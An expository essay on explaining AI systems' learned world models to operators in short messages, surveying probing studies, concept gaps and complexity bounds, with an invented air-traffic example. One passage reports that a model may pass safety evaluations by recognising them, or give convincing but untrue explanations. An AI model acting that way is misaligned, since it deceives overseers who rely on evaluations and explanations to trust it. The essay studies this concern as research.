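# Explaining a machine's learned world model to its operators in short messages

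## An operator, a learned model and a short message

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable explanations of why an AI system produced a given output. Engineers want these explanations to debug a system, and regulators want them to audit it. Operators run or supervise the system and must decide whether to accept, change or stop what it does. They have much less time to read, so they need a short message, an explanation brief enough to read and use in the time available. Researchers disagree about how much of a complicated system's workings such a message can convey, and the problem arises even in ordinary situations.

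In an invented example, an air traffic controller is watching two aircraft at the same altitude. Aircraft A is flying north, and aircraft B is flying west, approaching from A's right. If neither changes course, they will pass about 3 nautical miles apart in six minutes. A trained neural network advises the controller to turn A right by 15 degrees, which takes it behind B. The screen shows "Turn A right 15 degrees, conflict with B", while the network's state at that moment is several thousand numbers.

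The case is invented because controllers do not yet get advice of this kind. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them. The rest of the scene is realistic. The basic course for British trainee controllers, which Carvell and colleagues adapted for testing machines, requires aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the controller has to act. Controllers resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's heading, speed or level, according to *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025). Sending A down 1,000 feet would therefore satisfy the rule just as well as the turn.

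### What the numbers are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers *x*, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. In a common version, the layer's output is max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of constants. This output becomes the next layer's input. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for a particular input.

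*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives a sense of scale from a neighbouring field. It describes a network used in a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. The network has seven inputs, including the distance between the two aircraft, their speeds and the previous advisory, followed by six intermediate layers and five outputs. Each output is the score for one possible advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. This procedure defines a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

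Two networks can have the same policy, giving identical advice in every situation, but compute that advice differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this point to argue against judging systems by their outputs alone in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. An explanation can therefore fit everything a system does and still be wrong about how the system does it. An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the system computes, not just plausible to the reader.

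Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a model's intermediate layers. Training keeps whatever improves the scores, and some of the resulting internal variables may track the state of the outside world, such as where traffic is thickening or which aircraft is about to climb. Variables that do this and influence the outputs make up a learned world model. When such a variable groups situations in a way that helps with the task, it is a concept, a reusable unit of knowledge. Under the definition used by Barez and colleagues, a concept need not have a natural human description. The concept gap is the mismatch between the concepts a machine uses and those its operators have.

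In the aircraft case, suppose that one number in a middle layer of the network rises with a certain mixture of small speed changes, climb rates and spacing among a dozen nearby aircraft, and that in the training data this mixture tended to occur shortly before pilots asked to leave their assigned level. When the number is high, the network scores turns above changes of level. Controllers have no word for the mixture, and even the long description given here is vague.

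### One decision or the whole policy

A controller who asks "why this turn?" wants an explanation of one decision. A regulator deciding whether to license the system wants an explanation of the whole model, including how it would behave in traffic that nobody has seen yet. Researchers call the first a local explanation and the second a global explanation.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines the distinction mathematically, with *f* as the system and *g* as a simpler function offered as its explanation. A global explanation has to stay close to *f* on every possible input, while a local one has to stay close only in a neighbourhood of the input at hand. For a given length, the best local explanation is therefore at least as accurate as the best global one. Rao also argues that local explanations can be much shorter. For a system with *d* inputs whose output changes at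 a rate of at most *L*, and an allowed error of δ, the length of a global explanation grows roughly as (*L*/δ)<sup>*d*</sup>, which is exponential in the number of inputs. The length of a local explanation for a neighbourhood of radius *r* grows only as log(*Lr*/δ).

The second bound is too generous. The proof works for a very small neighbourhood, because the output hardly changes there and a single number can describe it. For a larger one, Rao relies on a program that returns the right value in each subregion, but does not count the space needed to store those values. If that were allowed, even a neighbourhood covering every input would have a short explanation, which contradicts Rao's own global result. It is still true that an explanation can be shorter when it covers a smaller neighbourhood.

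"Conflict with B" may be an adequate explanation of the advice in the current situation, but the message leaves out the conditions under which that explanation holds. If B speeds up by 20 knots, the controller cannot tell from the message whether the advice would stay the same.

A local explanation can also mislead when an input never varied in training. In a small experiment reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or holding course. At each step they calculated how strongly the network's highest score would respond to a slight change in each input, and plotted the results as a bar chart. The bars for the zone's coordinates were tallest while the aircraft was skirting the zone,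 which Mehmeti and colleagues took as a sign that safety was dominating the decision. The setup gives this natural reading little support, because the zone stayed in the middle of the grid throughout and the network never encountered it anywhere else in training. The bars could therefore be tall even if the network was not tracking the zone at all.

### The argument

The case for thinking that short messages have a built-in weakness runs as follows.

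1. A capable system holds its knowledge in internal variables, many of which match no human concept.
2. A complete description of that knowledge in human terms is long.
3. An operator can use only a short message.

So a short message leaves out or misstates part of what the system is acting on.

4. What the message leaves out can matter to the decision.

This argument has a gap. Its premises about unfamiliar concepts and long descriptions concern everything the system has learned, while its conclusion concerns what the system is acting on in one case. The conclusion follows only if a single decision draws on so much of the system's knowledge that a true account of that decision would also be too long. Some decisions do, but others depend on one fact, and six words may be enough to explain them fully. The conclusion is therefore safest as a claim about some decisions, and how many has to be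 determined for each system.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) build their case on the premise about unfamiliar concepts, which they say they are assuming. They expect close inspection to show differences even in concepts that a machine and a person seem to share, such as whether a text is positive or negative in tone. They also discuss the opposing view that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since larger models have handled more and more of what people handle. They reply that systems which outperform people will widen the gap, because people do not yet know how to do what such systems do. Both views are extrapolations, and only looking inside trained systems can settle the question.

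If this premise were false, the problem would be smaller but would remain. Each internal variable would have a human name, and the writer of a short message would only have to choose which ones to mention. The message might be incomplete, but everything in it could still be true. The concept gap adds a risk of misstatement, because a writer with no word for a variable has to use the nearest word available. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may still be able to describe any machine concept, though at length.

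The premise about length is mathematical. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable to people and completely faithful. They use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, reasoning that people cannot use an explanation that is too long to read and remember. The theorem does not depend on the concept gap, because it applies to explanations in any language. It does assume that the environment is complex, which is a fact about the world that the theorem cannot establish. In a simple enough domain, the whole policy is short enough to fit on a card, so the premise fails.

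A few sentences seem unlikely to capture a collision-avoidance policy, even one with only seven inputs and five possible outputs. Julian and colleagues started from a policy stored as a table of 600 million numbers, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. Their best single network reduced this to 2.4 megabytes, about as much text as four novels, but its advisory still differed from the table's in about 2% of situations. Decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests and much easier for a person to follow, disagreed with the table in more than 6% of situations even at sizes approaching 100 megabytes. These figures reflect one team's methods and don't rule out a shorter description.

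The claim that operators can use only a short message is also empirical, but it concerns people and their work, and it is plainly false of some people. Mehmeti and colleagues report that the European aviation authority, EASA, distinguishes explanations for developers, for the end users of a system, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards. An accident investigator with three months can read a long explanation, but the controller in the invented case has six minutes and other aircraft to watch. Even the controller might get around the limit by doing the long reading in advance. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts, so that someone who has learned a word can later take in a great deal from it quickly.

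A message is actionable if it lets the operator choose a better action than they would have chosen without it, and it can do this while leaving out nearly everything. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that drivers manage well with a speedometer and a fuel gauge, which show very little of what is going on in a car. They argue that displaying a few important dimensions of a network's internal state could likewise be enough. Based on their own theorem, Suzuki and Wang similarly advise explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. If omissions never affected decisions, operators would lose nothing even if the first three premises were all true.

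The invented case shows how an omission could matter. The controller reads "conflict with B", which is true, and prefers not to lengthen A's route, so sends A down 1,000 feet. This resolves the conflict and complies with the rules. But the network had scored the turn higher because of the unnamed mixture in the surrounding traffic, which tends to come before requests to change level. A few minutes later an aircraft below A asks to climb, and the controller has a second conflict to solve. If the message had read only "prefer a turn; levels may not hold", the controller could have acted on it without understanding the mixture. The explanation therefore need not be complete, but someone has to know which omitted part matters before the message goes out. The reader of the message is badly placed to judge that, and the designers may be too. Barez and colleagues call the step from a network to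 a model that people can read "inherently lossy", and add that it remains unclear how much information is lost.

Designers of decision aids and alignment researchers care about these messages for different reasons. Designers want controllers, doctors or pilots to take good advice and reject bad advice. They usually assume that the system is built to help, and they accept that a message must leave things out to be quick. They count a message as successful if the person and the machine together do better with it than without it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worry about knowledge that a system has and people cannot get at, and they do not assume that the system is helpful. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may pass a safety evaluation because it has learned to recognise evaluations. Similarly, a system trained to give explanations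 that people approve of may learn to give convincing ones, whether or not they are true. Getting at what such a system has actually learned is called eliciting latent knowledge. A designer can often tell whether a message helped by watching the traffic afterwards, but an alignment researcher wants to know whether the message was true, even when the outcome would come too late or nobody could recognise it as bad.

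## Learned world models and their distance from human concepts

The first premise of the argument is that a capable system holds its knowledge in internal variables, many of which match no human concept. Since 2022, researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence that networks do more than reproduce surface patterns in their training data and have internal variables that track their domain. This evidence comes mostly from small artificial worlds in which the researchers know every fact that a network could be tracking. The claim that many of these variables match no human concept is much harder to test, because the usual way to find a variable inside a network is to start from a concept one already has.

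### Reading a variable, then changing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network's activations encode an aircraft's position. The researcher runs the network on thousands of inputs, saves one layer's activation each time, and labels it with the true position. The researcher then trains a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the label from the activation, and tests it on inputs held out from training. The most common kind, a linear probe, only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the activation. It can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the network must already have put the information into an accessible form.

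A probe can read a position from an activation even if the network never uses that information. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher performs an intervention, which means editing the activation so that it encodes a different position, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes to suit the new position. A learned world model has to influence the system's outputs, so a probe alone cannot establish that the network has one.

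Li, Hopkins and colleagues carried out both steps in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from games. They never showed it the board or told it the rules, yet more than 99% of its moves were legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Probes could recover the contents of the squares from its activations, and when the researchers edited an activation to encode a board that differed from the real one, the predicted moves changed accordingly. This suggests that the model wasn't relying only on statistics about which moves tend to follow which.

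The original probes had to be non-linear to work well, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated way. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler account, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. The network coded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was enough, and a simple linear edit changed the network's moves. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can easily translate between the two schemes, but the researchers' concept did not quite match the network's, and this made a simple variable look complicated.

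Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello moves. They concluded that all seven had recovered the layout of the board and learned very similar features.

### An accurate map and an incoherent one

A network that predicts well, as Othello-GPT does with legal moves, may still have a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. Their most accurate network, trained on random walks through the streets, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. They then reconstructed the street map that its routes implied. The reconstruction started from the real intersections and departed from the true map only when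 a route could not fit it, yet the resulting map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. The network's routes also became much worse when the researchers repeatedly forced the taxi away from its destination.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random walks. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the network's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in the activation. By comparing new activations with these averages, they identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

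Their intervention in effect moves the taxi to another intersection. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted the first intersection's direction from the activation and added the second's. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of trials when they used randomly chosen intersections. Streets were somewhat harder to find. Probes given a location and a legal turn identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

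The network could produce an incoherent map from an accurate one because it stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, while the rides used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. Late in a long ride that is still far from its goal, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the direction of another intersection can become stronger. The network then becomes more likely to choose turns that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on rides with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%.

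The earlier verdict still holds for some taxi networks. Beckmann and colleagues also examined networks trained on shortest routes or on noisy versions of them, and could reliably identify fewer than one intersection in five. These networks almost never completed a ride with forced detours. They contained a variable for the compass bearing of the destination, and steering that variable changed the taxi's course. Because they represented very little of the street layout, an explanation of their turns in terms of that layout would have been plausible but false.

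Even the network with the good map can be hard to explain accurately in a short message. "Turning left at this corner" would usually describe what it is acting on. But during a slip, the network computes its turn from the wrong corner, so a message based on the taxi's true position would misstate the cause. These slips are concentrated in unusual situations, when an operator most needs the message.

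### Physics in video models

A street grid has a finite number of locations and fixed rules for moving between them. Video models have to represent something closer to the physical world, and some developers present them as future simulators for training robots. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed two families of network that turn video into activations, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The probes had to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as a cube turning into a cone. In every V-JEPA 2 model, probe accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network.

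They next used simulated clips of a single ball whose exact motion they knew. They could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from a third of the way through the network. Direction was spread over tens of dimensions, and the researchers had to change dozens of them together to control it. The part of the activation that encoded direction also had almost nothing in common with the part that separated possible from impossible events. A video game's physics engine, by contrast, would hold direction in one or two numbers and reuse them wherever direction mattered.

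The odd form of the direction variable need not create a concept gap, because a message can state the ball's direction if a probe can read it, however many numbers the network uses to store it. The separation between the two parts of the activation matters more. A person would naturally explain that a clip looks impossible because the ball reversed direction, but the network does not seem to use its direction variable to make that judgement.

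Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied models that generate video by removing random noise step by step. They ran this process backwards from real clips to recover the internal states a model would have passed through to produce them. Linear probes on the best model's states separated plausible from implausible clips with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that enters the network did no better than chance, so the network must have built the signal. Yet models of this kind also generate videos that break physical laws. An accurate report that an internal state registers implausibility could therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do next.

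Esmati and colleagues intervened by adding noise to one part of the network at a time while it generated a video, but they used their own probes to judge how plausible the result was. This is a weaker test than the Othello one, where the rules of the game determine which moves are legal.

### Two overlapping sets

These studies support the claim that networks can have world models, at least in part, but give much less evidence about how far the variables in those models are from human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues describe this difference with two overlapping sets, *H* for the concepts people have and *M* for the concepts a machine has. The part of *M* outside *H* contains whatever general pattern led the program AlphaGo to play its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and nobody has fully explained it.

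Hewitt and colleagues illustrate their doubt about shared concepts with the "sentiment neuron", a single number in a language model. OpenAI researchers found that, on one standard collection of texts, this number correlated well with whether a text was positive or negative. A variable could match human judgement on film reviews but not on letters of condolence, for example, and an operator who read "sentiment: negative" would have no warning of the mismatch.

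*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on machine concepts that have no adequate human counterpart, which it calls xeno-representations. It begins with a counting argument. A property of a network's internal state is any set of possible states, such as all the states in which a certain number exceeds 2. Human descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so they can be put in a numbered list. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that the sets of states cannot be listed this way, so some properties have no description.

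This does little to support the premise. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network has a finite number *N* of possible states and 2<sup>*N*</sup> properties, each of which a long enough list could describe. Nearly all of those properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in how the network works. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge both points and leave it to experiments to determine whether trained networks use any of the properties that people cannot describe.

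Their criticism of existing experiments is stronger. A probe needs labels, which people supply. The Othello researchers looked for a board and found one, and the taxi researchers looked for intersections. However many such searches succeed, they cannot show what a network contains beyond the concepts people looked for. Methods that search without labels have a milder form of the same bias, since researchers tend to judge the results by whether they can name them.

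Some machine concepts may be unfamiliar at first but become understandable with effort or a good explanation. Others, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls alien concepts, would resist any effective translation. According to the paper, much of the field depends on the bet that networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Neither this bet nor the opposing premise that there are many such concepts is based on a count.

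Pierucci and colleagues sketch a possible search for an internal structure that recurs across many inputs, changes behaviour in a repeatable way when researchers edit it, and attracts only weak or inconsistent descriptions. Researchers could then locate and control the structure without knowing what it represents. The third criterion is the least reliable, because a poor method of generating descriptions may be the only reason they are inconsistent.

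The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* guesses where a search would succeed. It predicts that concepts for everyday objects will stay close to human ones even in very advanced systems, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It also predicts that theoretical concepts will drift, as they have in the history of physics, and that systems will invent specialised concepts for particular tasks, much as chess players needed the concept of a pawn only once there was a game. In air traffic control, a network's variable for "aircraft" might closely match the controller's concept, while its variable for the unnamed mixture of speeds, climb rates and spacing would be specialised.

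### Comparing categories

Even if researchers cannot list everything in *M*, they can measure how closely a machine's groupings agree with concepts that people certainly have. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this with data from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people judged whether items belonged to categories such as furniture, birds or clothing, and how typical each item was. They compared the combined data, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the activations of more than 40 language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

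The researchers first used *k*-means to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, placing items with similar model activations together. They then compared each model's clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Every model beat chance, and the average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

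Agreement between models and people was weaker within categories. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers checked whether "robin" was also closer than "penguin" to "bird" in a model's activations, and correlated these similarities with the human ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same ranking, and BERT reached 0.38. This comparison is a crude way to extract a ranking, so a low correlation does not show that the model lacks it. But it does mean a model can place an item in the category a person would choose while arranging the items within that category quite differently.

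Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade between compression and meaning. A few large categories are cheap to store but lump unlike things together. They score a grouping *C* of a set of items *X* as

complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better and β sets the relative weight of the two terms. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is:

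log<sub>2</sub>|*X*| − (1/|*X*|) Σ |*C<sub>c</sub>*| log<sub>2</sub>|*C<sub>c</sub>*|,

where |*X*| is the number of items and |*C<sub>c</sub>*| the number in category *c*. For eight items in two groups of four, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If each item has a group to itself, it is 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's activation and the average activation of its group, so it falls to zero when every item stands alone.

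The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that are statistically wasteful but richer in meaning. However, the comparison favors the models' clusters, because distortion is a distance between the model's own activations and *k*-means chooses clusters to make that distance small. The human categories arose without reference to any model's activations, so they were very unlikely to score better. The agreement scores are better evidence about the gap between model and human concepts than the efficiency scores.

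The result suggests that category words are safer than fine comparisons in a short message. For example, "conflict" may refer to much the same situations for the network and the controller, while "a typical conflict" might not.

### Do capable models converge?

People who expect the gap between machine and human concepts to close by itself as models grow can cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues reason that because the networks all learn from the same world, their models of it should grow more alike as they improve.

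Testing this requires a way to compare activations whose individual numbers do not correspond. One method measures whether two networks represent the same items as similar. An image model processes *n* pictures and a language model processes their captions. Each item's *k* nearest neighbours are then identified in each model's activations, and the score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities between all the items.

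Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that network size alone can raise such scores. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated sets of activations, and that score grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the activations divided by the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculating the scores. They counted a real score only if it stood out from the shuffled ones. Most of the apparent convergence in whole-pattern measures such as CKA then disappeared. Agreement about which items were nearest neighbours survived, but the distances to those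 neighbours did not agree.

The surviving agreement may be coarser than "nearest neighbours" suggests. The original study compared ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures, a collection so small that the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger collections. Image and language models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 items, but only 0.8% with 15 million. In the larger collection, an image model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Keeping the number of neighbours at ten makes the test stricter as the collection grows, and agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues increased that number in proportion. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement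 even under the stricter test. Image and language models thus seem to share broad categories and to differ within them, as Shani and colleagues found for language models and people. Stronger language models tend to agree better with vision models, but Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levels off in recent models.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that the activations of language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters are most alike in the layers that process the input and less alike in those that turn it into a decision. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on CKA, a measure of similarity. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from a shared design. CKA can easily mislead, since networks that have learned nothing can score this high.

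Some of the disagreement is about what should count as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that two models can agree by many different criteria, some stricter than others, and that the criteria a pair satisfies describe what the two have in common. An operator would need a strict criterion, because two systems in the aircraft example could both recognise a conflict and still differ on whether a turn is better than a change of level.

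Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could independently arrive at the same variable and people could still have no concept for it. The convergence hypothesis therefore helps operators only if people are converging on the same representation too.

### When one agent's variables translate into another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) think that people and machines share many concepts. They point out that children learn words from a handful of examples, which they could do only if they already had the likely meanings in mind, and that neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret. One objection to the second point is that people find what they look for. The paper's main contribution is a theorem about when two agents' variables must be translatable.

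In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned probability models of the same environment. They observe two parts of it, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and make identical predictions about them. Each agent explains the observations using its own hidden variables, which Wentworth and Lorell call latents. Alice's latent Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when Λ satisfies two conditions.

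- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>. In symbols, *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough on its own to determine Λ, so that Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

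A latent that satisfies both redundancy and mediation is a natural latent, and temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizeable region gives the same temperature, which is redundancy. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing about the detailed motion of molecules in one region from their motion in a distant one, which is mediation.

The guarantee holds because Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so it must capture everything the two parts share. Alice's latent can be recovered from either part, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must determine it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent, since *X*<sub>1</sub> accounts for everything it shares with *X*<sub>2</sub>, or he could use *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can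 compute it from each part alone.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, but they can differ if the coin is almost fair, so redundancy fails by about 0.06 bits. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

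The theorem's requirements are demanding. The agents must divide the observations into the same two parts and agree in their predictions about both. Each agent's latents must account for all the dependence between the parts. A natural latent may not exist, even approximately. When one does, the theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it or whether it would fit into a short message.

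The theorem is most useful for human concepts that are natural latents. If temperature is one, then any machine that predicts the gas as people do, and has latents that account for the dependence between regions of the gas, must hold enough information to recover the temperature. This could explain why probes so often find familiar concepts. The theorem is harder to apply in the other direction, because it guarantees that a machine's concept is a function of the operator's concepts only if the operator makes the same predictions about the relevant observations. Operators consult a machine largely because it predicts some things better than they do, and the guarantee does not cover those things. In the aircraft example, the network anticipates requests to change level and the controller does not, so the theorem does not guarantee that the controller's concepts determine the unnamed mixture.

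### Contents that people may be unable to express

Wentworth and Lorell ask when translation is certain to be possible, while the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) that an AI system's outputs might have meanings that no human language can express. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody can work out why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather, traffic and other data, and picks out a crucial factor that shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. Or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so thoroughly that people could not tell what sort of thing they were looking for.

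In that case people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, and might learn the category from examples. In Cappelen and Dever's second case, people lack even that starting point. A map-making system that is free to redesign its own methods could adopt unfamiliar geometries and mix space, time and politics in a single scheme, until people no longer recognised its output as a map. Even when a system prints an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk", the words do not necessarily mean what a person would mean by them.

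An opponent could reply, following the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, that patient interpreters can always work out a translation by watching how a speaker behaves. Cappelen and Dever answer that interpreters may find that none of their own categories sort things as the machine does. The method also relies on attributing beliefs and desires to the speaker, and a machine may have neither. This shows that a machine could have contents that human interpreters cannot translate. Cappelen and Dever call their work exploratory and offer no evidence that any existing system has such contents.

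Cappelen and Dever are fairly hopeful that people could cope with machine contents that have no exact human equivalent. People could use the closest human content, meaning one that is similar, overlaps with the machine's, or plays the same role in guiding action. The resulting message would be only approximately true. They could also adopt the machine's content by using a new word for it, but Cappelen and Dever warn that this can be too easy. If "gloobish" just means "has the feature the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", anyone can use the word without learning anything about the feature. To acquire the content itself, people would have to stand in the right relation to the system for their word to take on the system's meaning, and nobody yet knows what that relation is.

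Even the thin version of the word could help a controller who had learned from experience that pilots in gloobish traffic tend to ask for new levels. But the controller would be relying entirely on that past pattern, and could not tell when the traffic had changed and the pattern no longer held.

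## Why a short explanation cannot be complete

The second premise of the argument is that a complete description of the system's knowledge in human terms is long. Even if every variable inside a network had a human name, describing all of them might take far too long. Testing this premise requires a way to separate the length needed to cover the subject from the length added by clumsy writing.

### The shortest program

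The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is low. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no such program, because there are too few short programs to produce every possible record. There are 2<sup>*k*</sup> strings of *k* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs shorter than *k* bits, so at least one string of every length cannot be shortened, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

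The same measure applies to an AI system treated as a function *f* from inputs to outputs. Its complexity *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that returns the system's output for every input. This can be far less than the size of the system. A network with a billion weights that always returned its input unchanged would have a complexity close to zero.

The choice of programming language changes *K*(*f*) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Rao treats this amount as negligible for complicated functions, but it matters for a six-word message, where a description may fit only if the reader already has a word for the thing described. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so researchers can use it to prove theorems but not to measure a particular network.

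### What follows from the definition

An explanation *g* is free of error if it gives the same output as the system *f* for every input. Rao proves that the simplest error-free explanation has complexity *K*(*f*), the same as the system itself, so any simpler explanation is wrong for at least one input.

Suppose that *g* is free of error and has a program shorter than the shortest program for *f*. Since the two functions agree on every input, that program also computes *f*, so *f* has a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible.

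The proof assumes nothing about learning, people or AI, and the result is little more than a restatement of the definition of "shortest". It does imply that no diagram or notation, however clever, can compress a complicated policy without limit. But the theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation will differ from the system on at least one input, which may never come up, so it doesn't establish how wrong the explanation must be.

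Rao tries to go further by setting a lower bound on the worst error of any shorter explanation. The bound equals the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs, so it is the same whether the explanation is a hundred bits too short or a billion. The bound is zero for outputs that vary continuously, such as a heading in degrees. Rao still concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. That conclusion would follow if the error had to grow as the explanation fell further short, but the bound does not establish this.

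Rao also argues that a shorter explanation must have an average error above zero, which is false when some inputs never occur. If a system behaves in a complicated way only in traffic that no controller will ever see, an explanation can ignore that behaviour and still be right every time.

### Performance, length and faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang prove a more informative theorem, because it takes account of how well the system performs and applies to explanations of single inputs. With lengths in bits, and leaving out a constant and some logarithmic terms, their inequality is

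E[−log<sub>2</sub> *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[length of *e<sub>X</sub>*] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)].

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is the output the environment requires, and E is the average over the inputs and outputs that occur. For a chatbot, *X* might be a question and *Y* a good answer.

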